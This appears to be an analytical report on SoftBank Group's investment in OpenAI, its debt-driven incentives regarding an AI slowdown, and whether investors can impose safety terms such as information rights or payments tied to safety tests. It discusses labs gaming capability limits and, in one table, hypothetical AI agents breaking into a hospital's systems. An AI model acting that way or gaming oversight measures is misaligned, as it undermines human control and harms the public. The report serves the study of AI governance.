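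The shares also move sharply without any news about safety. They closed nearly 14% higher on 10 November, according to Kageyama's *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (2026). Ten days later they fell by as much as 16.6%, after a poor day for American technology stocks and a disappointing end to Anthropic's first day of trading. At the lowest point, the company had lost about ¥3.3 trillion ($21 billion) in market value. September's drop shows that investors expected a slowdown to be bad for AI companies, but it's a poor measure of how much a slowdown would cost SoftBank Group.

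A fall in SoftBank Group's share price makes issuing shares a less attractive way to raise money, which leaves the group more dependent on lenders. It doesn't change the group's loan-to-value ratio (LTV), because the company doesn't count its own shares among its holdings.

### The November results

SoftBank Group reported on 10 November that it had lost ¥1.115 trillion ($7.02 billion) in the three months to September. The loss on power equipment made up about half of that. Morningstar reported that analysts had expected a small profit, and the shares fell as much as 11% the next day. Financing costs for the six months more than doubled, from about ¥340 billion to ¥790.7 billion, according to KIJIKUL's *ソフトバンクＧ7680億円赤字！データセンター投資を襲う逆風の正体とは* (2026). That is about ¥4.3 billion a day, though this figure includes subsidiaries such as SoftBank Corp. as well as the parent.

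SoftBank Group recorded no gain on OpenAI in those six months. Its cumulative gain was $45.0 billion in both June and September, because it bought the new shares at the price it already used to value the old ones. In the same quarter of 2025, OpenAI had contributed a gain of ¥2.2 trillion, nearly as much as the group's whole net profit. To stay profitable at its current level of spending, SoftBank Group therefore needs OpenAI's valuation to rise or its other investments to do well.

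*Softbank-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, reported in December that OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was about 20% below plan and had effectively not grown since the end of the third quarter. Fortune also reported that growth was stagnating. Neither report shows that safety measures caused the stall. If it continues, it could reduce the value of SoftBank's stake as much as a slowdown would and make OpenAI more eager to release new models quickly.

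### Whether debt is a reason to oppose a slowdown

Debt magnifies SoftBank Group's losses, but only moderately. Even at a loan-to-value ratio of 22%, a 10% fall in all its holdings cuts net asset value by 12.8%. An investor with the same holdings and no debt would lose 10%, so most of the risk from OpenAI's valuation would remain without the borrowing.

Interest is a modest cost too. If SoftBank Group pays 8% on the $30 billion it invested in 2026, waiting a year costs it $2.4 billion, about 2% of the value of its OpenAI stake. A 10% fall in OpenAI's valuation would reduce the stake's value by $11 billion.

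SoftBank Group's debts matter more because of their deadlines. One loan is due in 2028, and another may require cash sooner if OpenAI's shares fall. Son has a target for net asset value in 2042, and an owner planning 16 years ahead could accept a two-year pause in exchange for a safer product. But if a slowdown came with a long fall in share prices, the group might have to sell good assets cheaply before the benefits of caution arrived. This gives it a reason to oppose a slowdown, especially one that delays OpenAI's listing.

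A serious accident could cost SoftBank Group far more than a pause. If an OpenAI model caused a catastrophe, customers might leave, courts might award enormous damages and governments might shut down training altogether. The group could lose its $110 billion stake in OpenAI, much of Arm's value and the tenant for its Ohio data centre. Harsh rules written in a panic would probably hurt the group more than moderate ones agreed beforehand.

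Suppose a one-year slowdown permanently cut the stake's value by 10%, and an accident would wipe the stake out. The slowdown would pay for itself only if it lowered the chance of an accident by at least 10 percentage points. If the shares recovered afterwards and interest were the only cost, a reduction of about 2 points would be enough.

Both thresholds are higher than the one for humanity as a whole, for which a 0.75-point cut in extinction risk would justify a year's delay even if ASI would end all death. In a catastrophe, SoftBank Group could lose no more than it owns, while the victims could lose their lives. A slowdown could therefore be well worth it for everyone else and still leave SoftBank's shareholders worse off. The group does have a financial interest in safety, but it is too weak to rely on.

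The effect on SoftBank Group also depends on the kind of slowdown. OpenAI could stop training more capable models but keep selling its existing ones, which would save money on research while still bringing in revenue. If every leading lab stopped at once, OpenAI would keep its place among them. SoftBank should mind such an agreement much less than a pause by OpenAI alone, during which customers could move to a competitor. It would still be exposed as a landlord, because OpenAI wants the Ohio campus partly for training.

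### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement of this kind. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a series of limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

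The company that SoftBank Group is paying to build ASI has said that it might be better not to build it, a position much closer to that of the people who signed the superintelligence statement than to Son's.

The effect on SoftBank Group would depend on how labs measured ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options for the next piece of text.

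A small change in such a limit would greatly change how much computing power developers could use. Under the 2020 formula by Kaplan and colleagues, a developer needs about 2.8 times as much compute (1 ÷ 0.95, raised to the power of 20) to cut a model's error, from which perplexity is calculated, by 5%. A slightly looser limit could therefore keep SoftBank's data centres busy. A fixed limit would remove much of the reason to build larger ones for training, though demand for running existing models could still grow.

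Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. Using it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without improving its prediction of text. A loose or easily gamed limit would cost SoftBank Group little, but it would also do little to protect the public.

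Son's podcast remarks against slowing down circulated in October, after the two chief executives had called for a slowdown. The remarks are the closest SoftBank Group has come to answering the September proposals. But they came before the November plan and don't show whether Son would accept limits that applied to every lab.

### Incentive and pressure

The accounts of SoftBank Group's loans and results describe no attempt to prevent a slowdown, such as a letter to OpenAI's board, a threat to withhold money, a vote to remove a cautious director, or lobbying against a safety law. A motive for opposing a slowdown isn't evidence that the company has tried to prevent one.

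Son's public statements are weak evidence of pressure from these debts, because he favoured speed before he had them. He was already predicting ASI within ten years in June 2024, three months before SoftBank Group first invested in OpenAI. His belief in fast progress more likely led to the heavy borrowing than resulted from it. The debt could still make it harder for him to change his mind.

OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that any pressure had limited effect. It paused some training in August, ruled out a 2026 listing in September and proposed limits on capability in November. SoftBank Group owned more than a tenth of the company throughout. SoftBank Group made its October payment on schedule, less than three weeks after the listing was postponed, though it had already committed to that payment. It was also reportedly among the investors in the November round, which an investor trying to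 punish OpenAI for caution would be unlikely to join.

SoftBank could still be putting private pressure on OpenAI, since a phone call from Son to Altman would leave no public record. OpenAI might have paused for longer, or listed even later, if its largest backers had encouraged it to. Its directors have to ignore shareholders' interests when they decide safety questions, but managers who expect to need another $30 billion have reason to keep investors happy without being asked. SoftBank Group's debts give it a reason to use its influence but also reduce that influence, because a company that has to borrow at around 8% has less new money to offer or withhold.

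## Whether an investor can and should set safety terms

SoftBank Group would lose far less in a catastrophe than the public would, so the case for it to demand safety terms from OpenAI rests mainly on harm to other people. That case has four premises:

1. SoftBank's money speeds up the development of frontier AI.
2. Faster development without matching safeguards raises frontier risk.
3. SoftBank could obtain safety terms at a cost it can bear.
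4. Those terms would lower the risk.

If all four premises are true, SoftBank is adding to a danger it could reduce with little sacrifice, and most people would think it should. But there are serious objections to each premise, and some replies that support one premise weaken another.

### Whether OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere

SoftBank Group supplied almost three-quarters of OpenAI's 2025 funding round and a quarter of its 2026 round. SoftBank Group reported the 2025 figures itself. OpenAI (2026) announced the 2026 total, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) gave the amounts from the three largest investors.

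| Round | Total | SoftBank Group | SoftBank's share | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $41bn | $30bn | 73% | $11bn from co-investors |
| 2026 | $122bn | $30bn | 25% | $50bn from Amazon, $30bn from Nvidia, about $12bn from others |

If other investors would have paid instead, SoftBank's money did not change the pace. SoftBank Group called the co-investors' part of the 2025 round "oversubscribed and upsized", meaning that other investors offered more money than the round could take. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) argue more generally in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little, because plenty of other investors will step in.

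But co-investors who wanted a share of $11 billion might not have been ready to supply $41 billion, and SoftBank Group didn't publish how much extra they had offered. In 2026, Microsoft, 24 other institutions that OpenAI named, and individuals who invested through banks together supplied about $12 billion. Without SoftBank, they would have had to supply $42 billion, unless Amazon or Nvidia paid more. OpenAI could have attracted some of the extra money by selling its shares at a lower price, but it would then have given up more of the company.

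Without SoftBank, OpenAI would probably have raised part of the money elsewhere, but more slowly. If it had replaced two-thirds, SoftBank's investment made the 2026 round $10 billion larger than it would otherwise have been, which is 8% of the total. That still equals five months of OpenAI's revenue at the time. At the Ohio campus's estimated cost per megawatt, it would pay for about 160 MW of computing capacity, including the chips.

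More computing power does seem to speed up progress. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Son said that the 2026 investment would accelerate OpenAI's research.

Faster progress at OpenAI isn't quite the same as faster progress everywhere. Google can fund AI research from its advertising profits and would have continued without SoftBank. But labs respond to one another, so a slower OpenAI would have given its rivals less reason to hurry. The first premise is therefore probably true, though SoftBank has affected the pace less than one might expect from an investment of $60 billion in two years.

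### Money for a careful lab

Supporters of the investment can accept that it speeds up OpenAI and still deny that it raises the risk. They can argue that if some lab will build ASI whatever SoftBank does, funding a careful leader is safer than letting a careless rival win. Capital also pays for safety researchers and the computers they use. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that broad investment "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, though he seems to have meant the risk of running short of money rather than frontier risk.

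A hypothetical example shows when the argument about a careful leader works. Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab are equally likely to reach ASI first. The careful lab would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won, and the careless lab would have a 10% chance.

| Case | Careful lab's chance of winning | Risk if the careful lab wins | Risk if the careless lab wins | Overall risk |
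|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | 50% | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Investment helps the careful lab | 60% | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| Investment also leaves both labs less time for testing | 60% | 6% | 11% | 8% |

In this example, losing a little testing time at both labs outweighs a considerable improvement in the careful lab's chances. If the labs differed more in how careful they were, the investment would be worthwhile. The argument therefore depends on how careful OpenAI is compared with its rivals, and on whether it would use a lead to slow down.

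There is mixed evidence about how careful OpenAI is. It paused some training in August 2026 and now spends heavily on monitoring its models. But Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that OpenAI's "Superalignment Team" broke up shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. The team was meant to work out how to control extremely powerful AI, which Sutskever called "the most important work for the long term". When OpenAI announced the $122 billion, it discussed chips, data centres and a "superapp" at length but did not mention safety. A fundraising announcement is partly an advertisement, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's budget. Still, none of the investors obtained a public promise that any of the money would go to safety.

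The objection also gives SoftBank a reason to ask for safety terms. If its money is good for the world only because OpenAI is careful, SoftBank should want some assurance that OpenAI will stay careful.

### Bargaining before the payment

An investor can ask for the most before it has paid, and at least two of OpenAI's investors got unusual terms at that stage. In the 2026 round, Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion at first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Bloomberg reported that the conditions required OpenAI to go public or reach a technological milestone. Amazon blacked out the milestone in its stock-exchange filing, along with the events that could cancel the $35 billion, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. By early August Amazon had paid the full $50 billion, although OpenAI had not gone public and Amazon had not disclosed which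 milestones released the money (Drecksler, 2026, *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, summarising the filing).

OpenAI let Amazon make 70% of its investment conditional on a milestone, in the same round in which SoftBank agreed to pay on fixed dates. Journalists have speculated that the milestone was AGI. If so, Amazon was rewarding OpenAI for reaching AGI sooner, and an investor could use the same mechanism to reward it for passing a safety test.

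According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft's investment of $13 billion over several years gave it the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its technology. SoftBank has invested about five times as much. A right to have two safety specialists read OpenAI's test results would be modest compared with the rights Microsoft obtained.

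SoftBank's position was weaker than these examples suggest, because Microsoft and Amazon also supplied cloud computing that OpenAI needed. Microsoft made its first investment in 2019, when OpenAI was a much smaller company with fewer investors offering it money. In 2026, OpenAI could have told SoftBank to accept the standard terms or not invest.

If OpenAI could easily replace SoftBank's money, that money does little to speed up AI and gives SoftBank little bargaining power. The harder the money would be to replace, the more bargaining power SoftBank has and the more responsibility it bears for the pace of AI development. SoftBank therefore can't consistently claim that its money is vital to OpenAI's progress but too unimportant to give it bargaining power.

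The cost would depend on the term. A right to information would take some of OpenAI's staff time and create a risk of leaks, so OpenAI might grant one in return for a slightly higher share price. If SoftBank had paid 1% more per share for one of its $10 billion instalments, it would have received about $100 million less in shares. That is a lot to pay for a right to information, but only a thousandth of the stake's value. A term that could halt a major product for months would cost far more, and OpenAI might refuse it at any price.

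Investors can also bargain together. SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia supplied 90% of the 2026 round, and OpenAI could hardly have replaced all three. But Amazon and Nvidia sell computing to OpenAI and profit when it trains larger models, so they may not have wanted to join SoftBank in asking for safety terms. SoftBank had another opportunity to bargain in November, while OpenAI was still raising money for its next round.

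### Influence after the payment

Once an investor has paid, it can sell its shares or try to persuade the company to change. Economists call these options exit and voice, and most research on them concerns pollution and other social harms at listed companies.

Selling shares rarely has much effect. Berk and van Binsbergen calculated how much divestment by socially conscious investors raises a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money. In their model, the increase depends on how much money those investors control, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. In the United States, where these investors control less than 2% of stock-market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies, the increase is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company raising $30 billion would have to offer investors about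 $1.3 million more a year. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview, *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk said that the increase is only 8 basis points even with a trade group's much higher estimate of socially conscious money. Share prices also changed little when companies joined or left a large social index.

These results describe large listed companies whose shares are easy to swap for others. OpenAI is unlisted and few buyers could afford SoftBank's stake, so a sudden sale might well push down the price at which OpenAI raises money. But the buyer would quite possibly care less about safety. Berk and van Binsbergen expect investors to have more effect by funding projects that nobody else would, or by using their votes to change a company's behaviour, than by selling.

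Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2021), in *Exit vs. Voice*, compared the two strategies in a mathematical model. Each company can stay dirty and do harm *h*, or pay a cost *d* to become clean. Investors give other people's welfare a weight *w*, where 0 is completely selfish and 1 means caring about others as much as oneself. In a binding vote, an investor compares her own loss with the benefit to society:

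vote for clean if *w* × (*h* − *d*) > her own share of the cost

Someone with small holdings in many companies bears almost none of the cost in any one company, so even a tiny amount of altruism (*w*) is enough when the harm exceeds the cost. Divestment requires much more. Nobody divests unless *w* times the harm exceeds three-quarters of the cost for the most altruistic investors. If the harm is 100 and the cost is 60, their *w* must be above 0.45. *Exit versus Voice*, the published version (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022), concludes that voice produces the best result for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. If most are purely selfish, exit works better than voice, though neither generally works well.

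Unlike the small shareholder in the model, SoftBank would bear about 13% of any cost to OpenAI. With the same numbers, its share of the cost is 7.8 and the net benefit to society is 40, so it should vote for safety only if its *w* is above about 0.2. If the harm were 600, ten times the cost, a *w* of 0.015 would be enough. Frontier AI could cause enormous harm, so even a mostly selfish investor might support a cheap precaution.

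SoftBank would also have to believe the harm is real. Broccardo and colleagues note that disagreement about the harm, *h*, has the same effect in their model as a difference in altruism. Son says he cares about humanity, but he expects technical progress to solve AI's problems, so he would vote much like a selfish investor. In the model, shareholders also have a binding vote, whereas OpenAI's shareholders don't vote on its safety decisions, so SoftBank could only make requests.

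Companies sometimes do what investors ask. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 64 works on how investors change companies. Five of those works counted how often companies granted investors' requests on environmental, social or governance matters.

| Period | Requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2009 | 2,152 | 18% |
| 2004–2013 | 147 | 33% |
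| 2005–2014 | 682 | 28% |
| 2005–2014 | 847 | 60% |
| 2007–2017 | 1,671 | 42% |

Across the five pooled samples, companies granted about a third of the requests. That figure may overstate investors' influence, because investors presumably choose requests they expect to succeed, and some companies might have made the changes anyway. But two of the studies found that companies' ratings from outside agencies also rose after shareholders made proposals.

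Kölbel and colleagues found that requests for cheap reforms succeed more often than requests for expensive ones, and that requests about governance succeed most often. Larger holdings also help. SoftBank would therefore have a fair chance of obtaining safety reports or an outside audit, but a poor chance of getting OpenAI to stop a training run. Groups of investors also did better when led by an investor from the company's own country, so SoftBank might do well to let one of OpenAI's American shareholders lead.

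### What other investors ask of AI companies

Shareholders of the big American technology companies have filed public proposals about AI, with little success. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, even as the number of proposals reached double digits for the first time. The most popular in 2026, with 18.4%, was a request for Amazon to explain how AI and data centres would affect its climate targets. A proposal to make the audit committee of Alphabet's board officially responsible for overseeing AI got 3.7%.

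Part of the fall reflects a wider decline in shareholder proposals. Investors submitted 275 environmental and social proposals to American companies in the first half of 2026, down from 482 a year earlier (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, 2026). Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission had also largely stopped reviewing companies' attempts to exclude proposals (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals, and none of them reached a vote. Founders also control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta.

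The best-known AI shareholder proposal of the year asked Alphabet to report on how governments use its cloud and AI services, and whether its oversight could prevent surveillance and other abuses. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the proposal had the support of more than 40 investors, who held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, also voted for it, although Alphabet's managers opposed it. The proposal failed on 5 June, as did the other nine shareholder proposals. Without the founders' extra votes, only two results at the meeting would have changed, those on executive pay and equal voting rights, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), so most other shareholders opposed this proposal or abstained.

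These votes are discouraging for anyone hoping that ordinary shareholders will make AI safer, but they are a poor guide to SoftBank's chances. The 40 investors held a tiny stake and made their request in public, after buying their shares on the market. SoftBank negotiates privately, buys new shares directly from OpenAI, and owns about 260 times as large a share of OpenAI as those investors owned of their company.

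The Norwegian fund also shows what an investor can ask for without running a lab. *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, sets out how the fund thinks companies should handle AI. The fund wants boards to be accountable for AI and to have enough expertise, and companies to give auditors or regulators the information they need to verify a system. It also wants additional controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks, and regular checks of risk management by independent outsiders. The document doesn't set capability thresholds, and a company can ignore it without losing any money, but it does cover human control as well as severe risks.

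SoftBank Group could publish a similar page within weeks and at almost no cost. The published expectations wouldn't bind OpenAI, but the public would learn what SoftBank asks about, and SoftBank would find it harder to explain why it kept funding a lab that didn't meet them.

### The 2023 board crisis

Even if SoftBank could get safety terms, they might increase the influence of people who want OpenAI to go faster. The main evidence for this worry is that OpenAI's investors helped undo a decision by its nonprofit board in November 2023.

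The board fired Sam Altman on 17 November by four votes to none. Its members relied partly on a report in which Sutskever, then a director, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI (Piedmont Exedra). Another director, Helen Toner, testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" and mentioned concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to CBS News. Safety was one of the board's concerns, but the dispute was mainly about whether the directors could trust Altman.

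Within two days, Microsoft, the investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global, and others were working to bring Altman back, as Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, reported. None of them could vote on who ran OpenAI. They had other ways to apply pressure:

- Thrive was leading a plan to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. It had not yet sent the money, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported that the purchase might not happen if Altman stayed away.
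- Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave. Toner testified that the offer made the staff's threats to quit more credible and gave Altman much more leverage.
- Some investors were considering lawsuits against the board, according to Bloomberg.

Five days after the firing, the board reinstated Altman. Sutskever said he changed his mind because he feared the crisis would destroy OpenAI. Most of the directors who had fired Altman then resigned, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, privately vetoed some proposed replacements and approved others. Luciano-Adams reported that Nadella testified he had suggested mostly business leaders and "didn't think the challenge was safety". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise the company.

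Investors did not cause the reversal alone. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, and they might have done so even without Microsoft's offer, though perhaps fewer would have had somewhere to go. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI would have been safer without Altman. If its staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the same work without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

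The crisis is still a good reason not to give investors general power over a lab, because these investors acted to protect their money and showed little interest in why the board had fired its chief executive. But they had no formal right to choose OpenAI's leaders. Their influence came from money that had not yet been paid and from Microsoft's ability to hire the staff. Refusing SoftBank a safety clause therefore wouldn't keep it from influencing OpenAI, because SoftBank may pay for the next funding round.

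### Terms that are hard to misuse

A better response to the risk of misuse is to choose terms that an investor can use only to make a lab more careful. A veto over releases doesn't meet this standard, because SoftBank could threaten to block a product unless OpenAI rented more of SoftBank's data centres. A board seat doesn't meet it either, because a director also has a say in decisions unrelated to safety.

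A right to safety information is much less risky. OpenAI could promise to send SoftBank the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testers' reports, and prompt notice of any serious incident. SoftBank could then ask questions, warn the Foundation's safety committee, or decide not to invest again, but the right wouldn't let it order or stop a release.

An investor might misuse the information by selling shares before bad news became public, or by urging OpenAI to keep an incident quiet to protect the share price. OpenAI could limit this by sending the same notice to the safety committee and to regulators, and by forbidding the recipients to trade until it had published the facts. SoftBank could appoint an outside specialist to read the reports, which would also make OpenAI's secrets less likely to reach its competitors in SoftBank's portfolio.

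It is uncertain how much an information right would reduce frontier risk. The information would help only if someone acted on it, and SoftBank might not. After the Hugging Face break-in, SoftBank already knew enough to ask for changes, but it made its October payment on schedule. An information right is most useful for problems that a lab hasn't disclosed, such as a failed test before a release. Its existence might also make OpenAI's managers slower to dismiss such a failure.

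Tying a payment to a safety test would put more pressure on OpenAI. SoftBank would pay $10 billion into escrow at a neutral bank on the agreed date, and the bank would release it to OpenAI when independent testers confirmed that OpenAI's safeguards worked. SoftBank couldn't get the money back, so it would have no reason to want OpenAI to fail the test. OpenAI would still receive the money eventually, but would have a strong reason to fix its safeguards first.

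Such a test could also become a formality. Kölbel and colleagues cite two studies of a voluntary international standard for environmental management. One found that companies that adopted it had better environmental performance, and the other found no discernible effect. A lab could pass a narrow test without becoming safer, especially if the contract fixed the test in 2026 and the models changed quickly.

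No published study has measured whether an investor's safety terms reduce the risks of frontier AI, and there may be no such terms to study. The fourth premise is therefore the least certain. Its weaker versions, such as that outside readers would sometimes catch a mistake, are more plausible than the claim that SoftBank could prevent a catastrophe.

### What follows if the premises hold

If a reader gives each of the four premises a 70% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. That is too low to conclude that SoftBank is doing something wrong, but high enough to justify a modest precaution, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. A 24% chance would be a poor basis for demanding a burdensome term such as a halt to training.

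SoftBank could have a reason to act even if its money doesn't speed up AI. If it can obtain a useful safety term without giving up much, the term does good whether or not SoftBank contributed to the danger. The first two premises mainly affect how strong the duty is, since people generally owe more to those they have put at risk than to those they could merely help.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, similarly distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. The principles aren't legally binding, but many investors use them. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Sustainability due diligence* refers to them when setting out what the manager expects companies to do for people they have harmed.

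| Connection to the harm | What the company should do | Example involving an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Causes it | Stop, and help to put it right | OpenAI's own agents break into a hospital's systems |
| Contributes to it | Stop contributing, press others to act, and help to put it right | A data-centre owner knowingly helps OpenAI evade a safety rule |
| Is directly linked to it | Press the responsible company to act; consider leaving if that fails | A small shareholder owns part of OpenAI |

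A minority shareholder is normally only linked to what its company does, without contributing to it. SoftBank Group can argue that this describes its position, because it doesn't choose or test OpenAI's models. But SoftBank has given OpenAI tens of billions of dollars of new capital to accelerate its research, whereas someone who buys existing shares from another investor gives the company no money. SoftBank also plans to supply the buildings where OpenAI will train future models. If one of those models caused a disaster that SoftBank had good reason to expect, it would be fair to say that SoftBank had contributed to it.

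Whether SoftBank would be contributing to a harm or only linked to it makes little difference to what it should do now. Under the principles, it should use its leverage in either case, and seek more if it doesn't have enough. A clause in the next investment agreement would be an ordinary way to do that. The distinction matters more after a disaster, because only a company that contributed is expected to help compensate the victims. It also limits the excuse that others would have provided the money, since the principles don't automatically excuse a company on that ground.

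The principles fit frontier AI risk imperfectly. They were written with harms such as forced labour in mind, where an investor can usually find out what is happening and who the victims are. Loss of control over AI is a possible future harm on which experts disagree. But the principles also cover potential harm, and under them companies should address the most severe harms first. A pandemic or human extinction would be among the most severe.

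### Leaving safety to states and labs

Many people would say that governments and labs should set safety terms, rather than investors. Labs understand their models far better than SoftBank does. Governments can impose the same rules on every lab, so a company doesn't lose customers by being careful. Voters can also remove a government that makes bad rules. Son is unelected, and he favours fast AI development and profits from it.

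Research on investors partly supports this view. Kölbel and colleagues concluded that sustainable investing helps to spread good practices but is unlikely to transform industries without new policies. A right to information is one such practice, but limiting how capable models may become is closer to transforming the industry. The Norwegian fund's managers also want comprehensive regulation of AI and note that many experts favour an international oversight body.

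But leaving safety to governments works only if they act in time. Broccardo and colleagues discuss shareholder action because governments often fail to control harms that companies impose on others, particularly across borders. Frontier AI risk is a clear case because an accident at a laboratory in California could kill people in Japan, yet the White House accord is voluntary and Japan's AI law sets no penalties. Labs also judge their own products under heavy commercial pressure.

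An investor's safety terms can coexist with the law. A lab can obey a regulator and also send its safety reports to a large shareholder, much as a company with a bank loan sends its accounts to both the bank and the tax office. However, politicians might treat private terms as a reason to delay legislation. SoftBank could reduce that risk by publicly supporting binding rules while it asks for the terms.

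Governments disagree about how much an investor should do. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an expert committee recommended in October 2026 that Norway's central bank take on greater responsibility for following up on the companies in which the country's oil fund invests. Norway can instruct the fund because the state owns it. Japan has no such authority over SoftBank Group, so any comparable duty would have to come from legislation or from SoftBank's shareholders.

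Son already accepts that societies should make rules for AI, so SoftBank could support a law requiring independent safety tests without giving up its plan to build ASI.
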